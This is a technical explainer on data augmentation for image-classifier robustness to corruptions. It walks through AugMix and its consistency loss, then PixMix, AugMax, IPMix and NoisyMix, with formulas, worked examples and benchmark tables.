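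Resampling is often the easier method to try first. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes software for handling data from several sources, recommends resampling and reweighting because models train faster with them and there are no extra settings to tune. Both methods require choosing groups, though, and *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that this choice can determine whether resampling helps. Some groupings improved worst-group accuracy, while others reduced it below the level reached with ordinary training.

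Balancing the groups also can't correct for changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy dropped noticeably for most existing methods in the comparison. For example, if the few training images of waterbirds on land are mostly of gulls, sampling those images more often teaches the network little about ducks on land.

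## AugMix: blending augmented copies of one image

AugMix distorts several copies of an image, averages them with the original and keeps the label. Unlike selective mixing, it doesn't need a suitable partner for each image. It also uses a consistency loss, which penalizes the network for making different predictions for the original and its augmented versions.

### The algorithm

AugMix starts from an image $x$ that has already had the usual random crop and flip.

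1. Draw three weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ from the distribution Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which makes every set of three positive weights adding up to 1 equally likely.
2. Build three augmentation chains. Each consists of one, two or three randomly chosen operations, with each length equally likely. Apply each chain to its own copy of $x$, drawing a new severity for each operation that has one.
3. Average the three results using the weights:

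$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

4. Draw $m$ from the uniform distribution Beta(1, 1) and blend the result with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 in the original and 160, 90 and 120 after the three chains. With weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average of the chains is 80 + 27 + 24 = 131. If $m$ is 0.4, the final brightness is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 131 = 118.6. On average, the original makes up half of the blend and each chain a sixth.

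The nine operations are horizontal and vertical shear, horizontal and vertical translation, rotation, posterizing, solarizing, autocontrast and equalizing. Posterizing reduces the number of brightness levels, and solarizing inverts pixels above a brightness threshold. Autocontrast stretches the brightness values over the full range, while equalizing spreads them evenly across it. Each chain has 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 possible sequences, not counting variations in severity and blending weights.

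The individual distortions can be mild. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment*, the default severity limits each distortion to the lowest three of ten levels, so a rotation is 0, 3.3 or 6.7 degrees in either direction, and a translation is at most about 7% of the image's width or height.

### Why blend several chains

A network trained on only a few fixed distortions can memorize them, so more variety should help. The simplest way to add it is to chain more operations, but the damage to the image accumulates. If one operation shifts part of the object out of the frame and the next posterizes what remains, later operations can't restore the lost content. Hendrycks and colleagues show that a long chain can turn a photograph into an unrealistic picture far from the original.

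AugMix can use up to nine operations per blend without applying more than three in a row. Subtracting the original from the blend shows how this limits the damage:

$$x_{\text{augmix}}-x=(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\big[\text{chain}_i(x)-x\big]$$

Measured by pixel differences, the blend is never further from the original than the most distorted copy, and on average it is at most half as far. If one chain brightens a pixel and another darkens it, the changes also partly cancel.

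Blending also produces images that no single chain can. For example, overlaying two copies of a photograph shifted by different amounts creates an image that looks like a blurred photograph. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) gives the same two reasons for blending in its own method: it widens the range of training images and keeps each one close to its original.

### Operations that overlap with the test corruptions

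Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the best combination of image operations. To follow the ImageNet-C rules, they removed contrast, brightness, colour, sharpness and Cutout, and added no noise or blur. The overlap with the benchmark is less obvious for colour and sharpness, but the colour operation changes saturation, one of the four extra corruptions, and the sharpness operation can also blur an image.

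Even without these operations, AugMix's augmented images still resemble some of the test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of operation at a time, overlaying several random versions as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations such as translation reduced the error substantially, while colour operations didn't help. Overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur. Solarizing also creates bright pixels that look like impulse noise.

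Mintun and colleagues then measured this resemblance for all 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. They used a trained network's features to compute the distance between each corruption and the most similar of 100,000 random augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with test error, so closer resemblance generally went with lower error. Only a small fraction of the training images had to resemble a corruption for the network to benefit.

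Blending is partly responsible for the resemblance. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) compared AugMix's training images with and without blending, and the blended ones resembled the common corruptions more closely. Some of AugMix's advantage on ImageNet-C therefore probably comes from indirectly simulating the test corruptions. That is still useful if real images have similar blur and noise, but it gives less reason to expect the same gain on other kinds of corruption.

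PyTorch's version includes the excluded brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness operations by default, though users can switch them off. MosaicML recommends the full set of operations for ordinary training, but warns that it is incompatible with testing on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C. An ImageNet-C score from a network trained with the full set isn't comparable with the published AugMix results.

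### The Jensen–Shannon consistency loss

AugMix runs the algorithm twice on each photograph, which gives two different blends. The network then classifies the original and both blends. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be its three predictions and $M$ their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much they disagree:

$$JS(p_0,p_1,p_2)=\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}KL(p_i\,\Vert\,M),\qquad KL(p\,\Vert\,M)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

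The full training loss adds this divergence, with a weight η, to the cross-entropy on the original:

$$L=\ell(p_0,y)+\eta\,JS(p_0,p_1,p_2)$$

The label $y$ appears only in the first term, which trains the network to classify the original image correctly. The consistency loss trains it to give the blends the same prediction as the original. Without the consistency loss, training applies cross-entropy directly to a blend, using the original's label.

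The AugMix paper doesn't give a value for η. *How to augment your ViTs?* (Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues, 2021) uses 12 and describes it as AugMix's value. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) also uses 12.

Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and the photograph shows a cat. The network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original, (0.7, 0.3) for one blend and (0.5, 0.5) for the other. The average is (0.7, 0.3), and the three KL terms are

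$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}=0.116$$

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3}=0$$

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}=0.087$$

Their average is about 0.068. At a weight of 12, this adds 0.81 to the loss, while the cross-entropy on the original is only −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The total is 0.92, nearly all of it from disagreement between the predictions. If the network predicted (0.7, 0.3) for all three images, the divergence would be zero and the total only 0.36, even though the prediction for the original would be less confident. With (0.9, 0.1) for all three, the total would be 0.105, so the loss is lowest when the network is both confident and consistent.

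The divergence also has a meaning in information theory. Suppose we pick one of the three predictions at random and draw a class from it. The divergence is the average amount of information the class gives about which prediction we picked. If the predictions are identical, the class gives no information. If each prediction assigns all its probability to a different class, the class identifies the prediction, and the divergence reaches its maximum of log 3, or about 1.10.

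The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed log 3 because $M$ is the average of the three predictions, so it assigns each class at least a third of the probability that any one prediction does. The ratio inside each logarithm is therefore at most 3. Hendrycks and colleagues state the limit as the logarithm of the number of classes. That is also correct, but for ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is 6.9, much looser than log 3. An ordinary KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit, so a single badly distorted image could dominate the loss for a whole batch.

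Comparing the original with two blends worked better than comparing it with one, and adding a third helped only marginally. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) also includes the label in the divergence, as another distribution alongside the predictions for several altered versions of an image. This single formula replaces both the cross-entropy and the consistency loss, but it is meant to handle wrong training labels rather than corrupted images.

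### What each part contributes

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the components separately with a Wide ResNet. The figures are error rates on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random chains with the consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains without the consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
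| Full AugMix | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random chains account for most of AugMix's improvement on CIFAR-10-C, reducing the error by 9.9 of the total 15.7 points without any blending. Blending removes another 3.9 points without the consistency loss, or 3.5 with it. The loss removes 2.3 points without blending and 1.9 with it, so blending helps more. Unlike the loss, blending also doesn't require the network to process extra images. On CIFAR-100-C, each helps more when combined with the other. The loss reduces the error by 2.8 points without blending and 3.9 with it.

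Adding Mixup to AugMix raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that manifold intrusion may become more common when a blend combines two images as well as several distortions. But mixing two images doesn't always make AugMix less accurate. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) reports that AugMix lowered the error across 19 types of corruption in CIFAR-100-C from 49.1% to 32.2%. Replacing the consistency loss with Puzzle Mix, applied to two AugMix images, lowered that error by another 2.3 points and the clean error by about 4 points. The effect of mixing two images may therefore depend mostly on how they are combined.

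The full method also lowered error on the other three networks in the AugMix paper, with the same settings. The CIFAR-10-C error fell from 30.8% to 15.0% for the weakest network and from 27.5% to 10.9% for a ResNeXt. On CIFAR-100-C, the average error across all four networks fell from 55.6% to 38.3%.

### Results on ImageNet

AugMix made ResNet-50 both more accurate and more robust. It lowered clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%, a relative drop of 6%, and mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, a relative drop of 15%.

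The corruption error fell for every corruption, by 21 points on contrast, 18 on motion blur and 15 on impulse noise, compared with 7 on brightness and 8 each on fog and pixelation. The gains on motion blur and impulse noise fit the resemblances that Mintun and colleagues describe. Blending a photograph with a solarized copy can also reduce contrast, because a bright pixel of 200 becomes 55 when inverted and the two average to about 128. However, the error also fell by 14 points each on Gaussian and shot noise, so these resemblances can't explain all the gains.

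AugMix may have benefited from longer training too. Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix and AutoAugment for 180 epochs, but don't list the baseline among the methods trained for that long. In separate tests with 90 epochs as the starting point, mCE changed little when they varied AugMix's settings.

Random operations alone helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR. A version with the same operations but no blending or consistency loss reached an mCE of 76.1, 4.5 points below the baseline, while AugMix lowered mCE by 12.2 points. AutoAugment, without the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, reached 72.7, but it requires a compute-intensive search to choose its operations.

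Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how steady the predictions are on ImageNet-P, a set of short videos in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by growing brighter or rotating. The flip probability is how often the predicted class changes between frames, and the flip rate is that probability divided by AlexNet's. AugMix lowered the average flip rate from the baseline's 57.2% to 37.4%.

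ImageNet-P includes translation and rotation, which AugMix also uses in training, but this overlap hardly affects the result. With those two perturbations excluded, AugMix lowers the average flip rate from 59.5% to 39.5%, about the same drop as when they are included. The largest improvement is on motion blur, where the flip rate falls from 62% to 30%.

AugMix also helped on renditions, which differ from photographs in more than blur or noise. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al.) reports that AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.9%. On ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, error fell by only 0.8 points.

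### The released model's mCE of 65.3

The AugMix code page offers a trained ResNet-50 for download. Hendrycks and colleagues report its mCE there as 65.3, compared with 68.4 in the paper, although both models were trained for 180 epochs. Its clean accuracy is 77.53%, or 22.47% error, close to the paper's 22.4%.

The difference most likely comes from the code. The code page describes its PyTorch training scripts as re-implementations, so the released model probably came from different software than the paper's results. The difference varies across corruptions in a pattern similar to that between the two baselines. On the three types of noise, the corruption errors behind AugMix's 68.4 and 65.3 averages are within two points of each other. On motion blur, the corruption error is 66 in the original paper and 59 in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which reports the same 65.3 average as the code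 page.

The 65.3 should therefore be compared with the 76.7 baseline, not the original paper's 80.6. Modas and colleagues use the 76.7 and also list plain accuracies, which are easier to interpret. AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.1% to 48.3% and reduced the accuracy lost to corruption from 38.0 points to 29.2. The model trained with AugMix still misclassified more than half of the corrupted images.

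### The cost of three forward passes

AugMix takes extra processor time to create the blends before training can use them. Its consistency loss also requires the network to process three images for every photograph, so a batch of 200 photographs becomes 600 images. When Umakantha and colleagues used the loss, they reduced their ResNet-50 batches from 512 photographs to 200 and trained on four graphics processors instead of two.

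How much blending slows training depends heavily on the hardware. Modas and colleagues found that training with AugMix took 1.2 times as long as standard training on a 100-class version of ImageNet. MosaicML, whose version omits the consistency loss, reports 1.1 to 10 times as long, because a slow CPU can fail to supply images fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

The obvious way to reduce computation is to leave out the consistency loss, and the official code has an option for this. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the result as slightly worse, which fits CIFAR-10-C, where the difference was 1.9 points, better than CIFAR-100-C, where it was 3.9. MosaicML's version, which omits the loss, raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the full method in the original paper. MosaicML also used the full set of augmentation operations, so the missing loss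 may not account for all of the difference.

The loss seems more useful for vision transformers. Umakantha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using several kinds of augmentation with and without the loss. The loss almost always helped the transformer, often raising its accuracy on corrupted images by close to five points, but it helped ResNet-50 with some augmentations and hurt it with others. The smaller batches may have affected these results, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the loss.

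### Changing the operations

PRIME keeps AugMix's structure of blended chains but replaces the operations with random filters, smooth warps and random colour changes. For a ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images was 49.7% with ordinary training, 60.7% with AugMix and 71.6% with PRIME. PRIME was less accurate than AugMix on clean images, at 85.9% compared with 88.7%. On the full ImageNet, PRIME without the consistency loss reached 55.0% on corrupted images, compared with 48.3% for AugMix with it, so the choice of operations can matter more than the loss.

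PRIME may again do better because its training images resemble the test set. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* found that PRIME's images were twice as close to the common corruptions as AugMix's. Blending PRIME's colour changes could imitate noise, although PRIME adds no noise in training.

AugMix also combines well with methods that change images more heavily. One of these, DeepAugment, passes photographs through an image-processing network whose weights have been deliberately disturbed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that ResNet-50's mCE was 65.3 with AugMix, 60.4 with DeepAugment and 53.6 with both, though using both raised clean error to 24.2%, slightly above the baseline. In the original AugMix paper, adding images redrawn in the style of paintings lowered mCE from 68.4 to 64.9 but raised clean error from 22.4% to 25.2%.

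*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers an explanation for such gains. AugMix produces many images close to each original, whereas DeepAugment and style transfer produce almost none. Adding AugMix to either method supplies these missing images, but combining DeepAugment with style transfer should help little because both lack them. The paper reports notable gains from adding AugMix to either method, consistent with this explanation.

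Researchers have continued to develop AugMix's basic design. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* proposes learning the severity of the operations during training instead of fixing it in advance. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness, and lists later methods that extend AugMix's mixing to image styles, spatial distortions and frequency patterns.

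## PixMix, AugMax, IPMix and NoisyMix: extensions of AugMix

Four later methods each change a different part of AugMix. PixMix blends in fractals and other pictures from outside the training set. AugMax searches for the blending weights that are hardest for the network. IPMix adds blending in small patches. These three methods keep each image's label. NoisyMix also mixes two images inside the network, along with their labels, so it belongs partly with the label-mixing methods.

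### How PixMix builds an image

Hendrycks and colleagues collected two kinds of images for PixMix, fractals and feature visualizations. They downloaded 14,230 fractals from curated collections on the art-sharing site DeviantArt. The 4,700 feature visualizations came from the early layers of several convolutional networks. Each is a synthetic image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible.

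For each training photograph, PixMix works as follows.

1. Start with the photograph or, half the time, with a copy altered by one random operation, such as rotation or posterizing.
2. Pick a number of mixing rounds at random from 0 to 4.
3. In each round, pick a partner, which is equally likely to be a freshly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection.
4. Blend the partner into the current image by addition or multiplication, with equal probability.
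5. Keep the original label and train with ordinary cross-entropy.

With these settings, about 61% of the training images contain at least one fractal or feature visualization, and 10% are photographs with only the usual crop and flip. Each image goes through two mixing rounds on average, and the network processes one image per photograph instead of the three that AugMix's consistency loss requires.

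Let $x$ be a pixel of the current image and $z$ the same pixel of the partner, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1. In simplified form, the two ways of blending are

$$\tilde{x}_{\text{add}}=a\,x+b\,z,\qquad \tilde{x}_{\text{mult}}=x^{a}\,z^{b}$$

PixMix draws $a$ and $b$ independently from Beta distributions, so they don't have to sum to 1. If a pixel is $x = 0.6$ in the photograph and $z = 0.2$ in the partner, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, addition gives 0.54 and multiplication gives 0.41. The difference is largest where the partner is black, because addition gives 0.48 and the photograph still shows, while multiplication gives 0 and hides it.

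### PixMix on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs. The table also includes two methods that don't mix images. Stylized ImageNet adds photographs redrawn in the style of paintings, and EDSR passes photographs through an image-to-image network with noisy parameters.

| Method | Clean error (%) | mCE | ImageNet-C̄ error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
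| Baseline | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| EDSR | 23.5 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 60.3 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 60.1 |

PixMix improved on the baseline in every column. Only Stylized ImageNet did better on renditions, and it raised clean error by 1.5 points.

Although PixMix adds no random noise to its images, it helped most on noise. Its average corruption error on the three noise types was 52, compared with 79 for the baseline. On the four blurs, its average was 79, compared with 83 for the baseline and 76 for AugMix. Noise accounts for about two thirds of PixMix's lead over AugMix. On the other 12 corruptions, PixMix averaged 69.3 and AugMix 71.4. Fractals contain a lot of fine detail, so blending them in may teach the network to ignore small-scale patterns that cover an object.

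The large gain on ImageNet-C̄ is also uneven. Three of its ten corruptions (plasma patterns, concentric waves and waves of a single frequency) account for 60% of the improvement, and average error on these three fell from 81% to 48%. Swirls and repeating waves look a lot like fractals and feature visualizations, so some of this gain may come from training images resembling the test corruptions, which Mintun and colleagues found to matter for AugMix. On the other seven corruptions, PixMix still had a lower error (43%) than AugMix (48%) and the baseline (52%).

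### Does structural complexity explain the gain?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that PixMix works because its pictures are structurally complex. Fractals have organized detail, which random noise lacks even though it is hard to describe pixel by pixel. They tested this by replacing the picture collection and training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The baseline's error on CIFAR-100-C was 50.0%.

| Pictures mixed in | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
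|---|---|---|
| Fractals and feature visualizations (default) | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| Feature visualizations only | 21.5 | 30.3 |
| Fractals only | 20.3 | 32.3 |
| FractalDB (black-and-white fractals) | 20.3 | 33.9 |
| No outside pictures | 19.9 | 34.1 |
| 300,000 natural photographs | 19.6 | 34.5 |
| Spectrum (computer-generated textures) | 20.7 | 36.1 |
| Dead leaves (computer-generated squares) | 21.3 | 36.2 |
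| StyleGAN (pictures from an image generator) | 20.4 | 37.3 |

The order partly supports the claim, because the feature visualizations and every set of fractals beat the natural photographs and the last three sets in the table. But compared with using no outside pictures, where PixMix blends only altered copies of the photograph being augmented, FractalDB was just 0.2 points better, and the natural photographs and the last three sets were worse. Structural complexity alone doesn't explain why one set of fractals helped and FractalDB hardly did. The two sets also differ in colour and in how people selected them. The comparison doesn't measure how complex any set is, and none of the sets is pure noise.

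The ImageNet results give some indirect support for preferring structure to noise. EDSR and PixMix had nearly the same mCE, but PixMix was ten points better on ImageNet-C̄. The two methods differ in many other ways, however, and the wave patterns favour PixMix.

Blending only altered copies of the photograph, without outside pictures, lowered the error from 50.0% to 34.1%, slightly better than the 35.4% of AugMix without its consistency loss. Using only outside pictures as partners lowered it to 31.1%, so either kind of partner provides most of the gain. The error stayed between 30.5% and 31.6% when the maximum number of rounds or the Beta setting was changed.

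The choice of pictures looked even less important in a later test. *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) tested six picture sets with its own mixing procedure and the same network design, and the errors on CIFAR-100-C ranged only from 28.4% to 29.2%. Dead leaves gave an error 5.7 points higher than the default collection in PixMix, but only 0.3 points higher in IPMix. Complex pictures may therefore help mainly when the mixing procedure provides less variety.

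### AugMax: searching for hard blends

AugMix produces varied images, but few of them are hard to classify. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) passed augmented images through a network that had never trained on them and found that few AugMix images landed near the boundaries between classes. Images from an adversarial attack, which changes pixels to cause mistakes, landed there but were much less varied. AugMax tries to produce images that are both varied and hard to classify by choosing the operations at random and the blending weights with an adversarial attack.

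Let $g(x;m,w)$ be the AugMix blend of a photograph $x$, where $m$ is the weight that balances the original against the chains and $w$ holds the weights of the three chains. AugMax looks for the weights that maximize the loss:

$$m^*,w^*=\arg\max_{m,w}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(g(x;m,w)),y\big)$$

With $x^*=g(x;m^*,w^*)$ as the resulting image and $\tilde{x}$ as an ordinary AugMix image, training then minimizes

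$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\,\ell(f_\theta(x^*),y)+\tfrac12\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\eta\,JS\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(\tilde{x}),f_\theta(x^*)\big)\Big]$$

The last term is AugMix's consistency loss with the hard blend in place of one of the two random blends. The search for the hard blend has four steps.

1. Build three random chains as in AugMix. Draw $m$ and three scores $p_1,p_2,p_3$ at random between 0 and 1, and turn the scores into weights that sum to 1 with the softmax function, $w_i=e^{p_i}/\sum_j e^{p_j}$.
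2. Blend the images, classify the result, and compute how the loss changes with $m$ and each score.
3. Move $m$ and each score by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, keeping $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend again.
4. Stop as soon as the network misclassifies the blend. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a limit of 5 updates on ImageNet and 10 on the smaller datasets.

Suppose all three scores start at 0.5, so that each chain has a weight of one third, and the attack always favours the first chain. Its weight rises to 38% after one update, 58% after five and 79% after ten, so even the longest search leaves the other chains some influence.

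AugMax images vary more than AugMix images, and Wang and colleagues found only a small gain until they also changed the network's normalization layers. Batch normalization, the usual kind, rescales each channel of features using its mean and variance over a batch of images. Their replacement, DuBIN, applies instance normalization to half of the channels. This removes each image's own channel mean and standard deviation, the same statistics that MixStyle mixes. The other half goes through batch normalization, with separate statistics for original and augmented images.

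### What AugMax gains and costs

The figures below are error rates on corrupted images.

| Test set and network | Ordinary training (%) | AugMix (%) | AugMax with DuBIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 25.3 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNeXt-29 | 28.3 | 10.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | 51.5 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | 52.2 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 65.0 |

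AugMax clearly helped on the CIFAR datasets but hardly at all on ImageNet, where mCE fell only from 83.1 to 82.6. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 69.8% with ordinary training, 68.1% with AugMix and 67.6% with AugMax. The small network used in these tests may lack the capacity for such varied images, since AugMix improved clean accuracy with the larger ResNet-50. When Huang and colleagues later compared the methods on ResNet-50, the gain was still small, with an mCE of 68.5 for AugMix and 67.4 for AugMax.

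Both the search and the normalization layers help reduce error. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100-C, AugMix had 35.4% error, and adding DuBIN lowered it to 35.0%. AugMax with separate batch statistics but no instance normalization had 34.9% error, and the full method had 33.7%. Each change alone reduced error by about half a point, and nearly half of the total reduction appeared only when Wang and colleagues combined them.

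Choosing harder operations instead of harder weights hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues picked the worst of five random severity settings and left the weights random, ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from AugMix's 37.3% to 43.1%. Choosing both the operations and the weights adversarially raised it to 61.4%, worse than ordinary training. A hard blend of mild distortions probably still shows the object, but the hardest distortions may remove the features that identify it.

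An ImageNet epoch on one graphics processor took 2,669 seconds with ordinary training, 3,622 with AugMix and 5,264 with AugMax. AugMax therefore takes about 1.5 times as long as AugMix, which is a lot of extra time for a half-point improvement in mCE. Standard adversarial training took 37,162 seconds per epoch. AugMax is faster mostly because it uses a form of attack that stops early.

### IPMix: whole images, patches and pixels

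Combining augmentations carelessly can cancel their benefits. Huang and colleagues applied Mixup, CutMix and AugMix together on CIFAR-100 and got 50.1% error on corrupted images, compared with 45.9% for Mixup alone and 50.0% for the baseline. They suggest that the images became too distorted and that mixing labels made manifold intrusion more likely. IPMix therefore combines three levels of augmentation without mixing labels:

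- **Image level:** operations on the whole picture, as in AugMix.
- **Patch level:** blending a fractal into a small square or a long, thin strip.
- **Pixel level:** blending a fractal into the whole picture.

One formula covers the last two levels. With $z$ as the fractal,

$$\tilde{x}=B\odot x+(1-B)\odot z$$

where the mask $B$ equals λ inside the patch and 1 outside it. For pixel-level mixing, the patch is the whole image. Inside the patch, this is a weighted average like Mixup's, and pixels outside stay the same. IPMix also uses three other ways to blend: multiplication, taking each pixel at random from one of the two pictures, and doing the same separately for each colour value.

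IPMix keeps AugMix's overall structure. It builds three chains of one to three rounds each and randomly makes each chain either image-level or patch-and-pixel. Each round of a patch-and-pixel chain mixes in a fractal half the time and an altered copy of the photograph otherwise. IPMix then averages the chains with random weights and blends the result with the original.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 180 epochs with each method.

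| Method | Clean error (%) | mCE | ImageNet-C̄ error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.9 | 78.6 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| AugMix | 22.6 | 68.5 | 54.3 | 61.8 |
| PixMix | 22.4 | 65.4 | 47.1 | 59.8 |
| IPMix | 22.2 | 63.0 | 47.9 | 57.4 |

IPMix had the lowest mCE and the lowest error on renditions, but PixMix was slightly better on ImageNet-C̄. One possible reason is that IPMix's operations overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Huang and colleagues write that there is no overlap, but they give brightness as an example of an operation, and brightness is one of the 15 corruptions. Overlap wouldn't explain the gain on renditions, and IPMix also had the best accuracy on a separate set of sketches, at 31.1% compared with 29.2% for PixMix and 28.5% for AugMix.

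All three levels reduce corruption error. On ImageNet, mCE rose from 63.0 to 65.1 without patch-level mixing, 65.6 without pixel-level mixing, and 66.2 without image-level operations. On CIFAR-100-C, patch-level mixing mattered least: error rose from 28.6% to 30% without it, to 33% without pixel-level mixing, and to 34% without image-level operations.

IPMix does not require a search for the best operations or a saliency map, and Huang and colleagues describe its extra computation as limited. In one of their paper's tables, the corruption error and adversarial error for TrivialAugment, a competing method, appear to be swapped.

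### NoisyMix: mixing features as well as augmented copies

*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2024) combines AugMix with Noisy Feature Mixup, which averages the activations of two images and adds random noise. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Take two training images, $x$ and $x'$, and make AugMix versions of both, $A(x)$ and $A(x')$.
2. Mix the two clean images with Noisy Feature Mixup, and mix their labels with the same coefficient λ.
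3. Mix the two AugMix images in the same way, with the same λ and the same noise.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the clean mixture, and add a penalty if the network's prediction for the augmented mixture differs.

If $N(x,x')$ stands for the noisy mixture, the loss is

$$L=\ell\big(f(N(x,x')),\,\lambda y+(1-\lambda)y'\big)+\gamma\,JS\big(f(N(x,x')),\,f(N(A(x),A(x')))\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the consistency loss. The formula compares two predictions, but the experiments compare three, as in AugMix. The AugMix images affect only the consistency term, which doesn't use the labels.

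The ablation shows that the parts depend on each other. Erichson and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with different combinations.

| Training | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.0 | 52.6 |
| Feature mixing and noise | 19.8 | 41.3 |
| AugMix images only | 20.9 | 36.0 |
| AugMix images and consistency loss | 19.5 | 33.1 |
| The same with noise | 19.1 | 33.3 |
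| The same with feature mixing | 17.9 | 30.7 |
| The same with both (NoisyMix) | 18.7 | 28.1 |

Adding noise to AugMix did not improve corruption robustness by itself, but it lowered the error by 2.6 points when combined with feature mixing. Feature mixing helped with or without noise. In the original AugMix experiment, by contrast, adding Mixup raised the error. The combination may work here because NoisyMix mixes at different depths of the network and compares mixtures with mixtures in its consistency loss.

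On ImageNet, Erichson and colleagues compared NoisyMix with publicly available ResNet-50 models, so the training recipes were not identical.

| Method | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C error without noise types (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.9 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| NoisyMix | 22.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

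NoisyMix leads AugMix by 4.0 points on ImageNet-C, but by only 1.9 points without the three noise corruptions and by about 12 points on those three alone. Since NoisyMix trains with white noise, its full ImageNet-C score overstates its robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. Its 4.7-point lead on renditions is better evidence of broader robustness, because those images contain no added noise.

NoisyMix also made predictions more stable on the slowly changing ImageNet-P sequences. The average flip rate was 58.0% for the baseline, 37.6% for AugMix and 28.5% for NoisyMix. PixMix, which has no consistency loss, had a flip rate of 51.1% in its own paper, and AugMix without the loss had one of 52.7%. Much of the stability therefore seems to come from the consistency loss. NoisyMix still needs the extra computation for that loss, and Erichson and colleagues describe the computation needed to train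 it as comparable to AugMix's.

Some of the robustness carried over when Erichson and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet models on CIFAR-10. Error on CIFAR-10-C was 22.9% for the baseline, 20.1% for AugMix and 18.2% for NoisyMix. Nearly all of the difference between AugMix and NoisyMix came from the noise corruptions. On the other corruptions, error was 11.4% for AugMix and 11.1% for NoisyMix.

### Where the four methods stand

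None of these papers compares all four methods in its main experiments. For each method, either its own paper or a test by another team includes a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix on CIFAR, so AugMix can serve as a common reference. The table gives error rates on corrupted images.

| Method | Results from | CIFAR-10-C: AugMix, then the method (%) | CIFAR-100-C: AugMix, then the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
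| AugMax | Wang and colleagues | 10.5, 9.6 | 37.3, 34.3 |
| PixMix | Huang and colleagues | 10.4, 9.0 | 35.0, 31.4 |
| IPMix | Huang and colleagues | 10.4, 8.4 | 35.0, 29.9 |
| NoisyMix | Erichson and colleagues | 11.2, 8.8 | 35.4, 29.0 |

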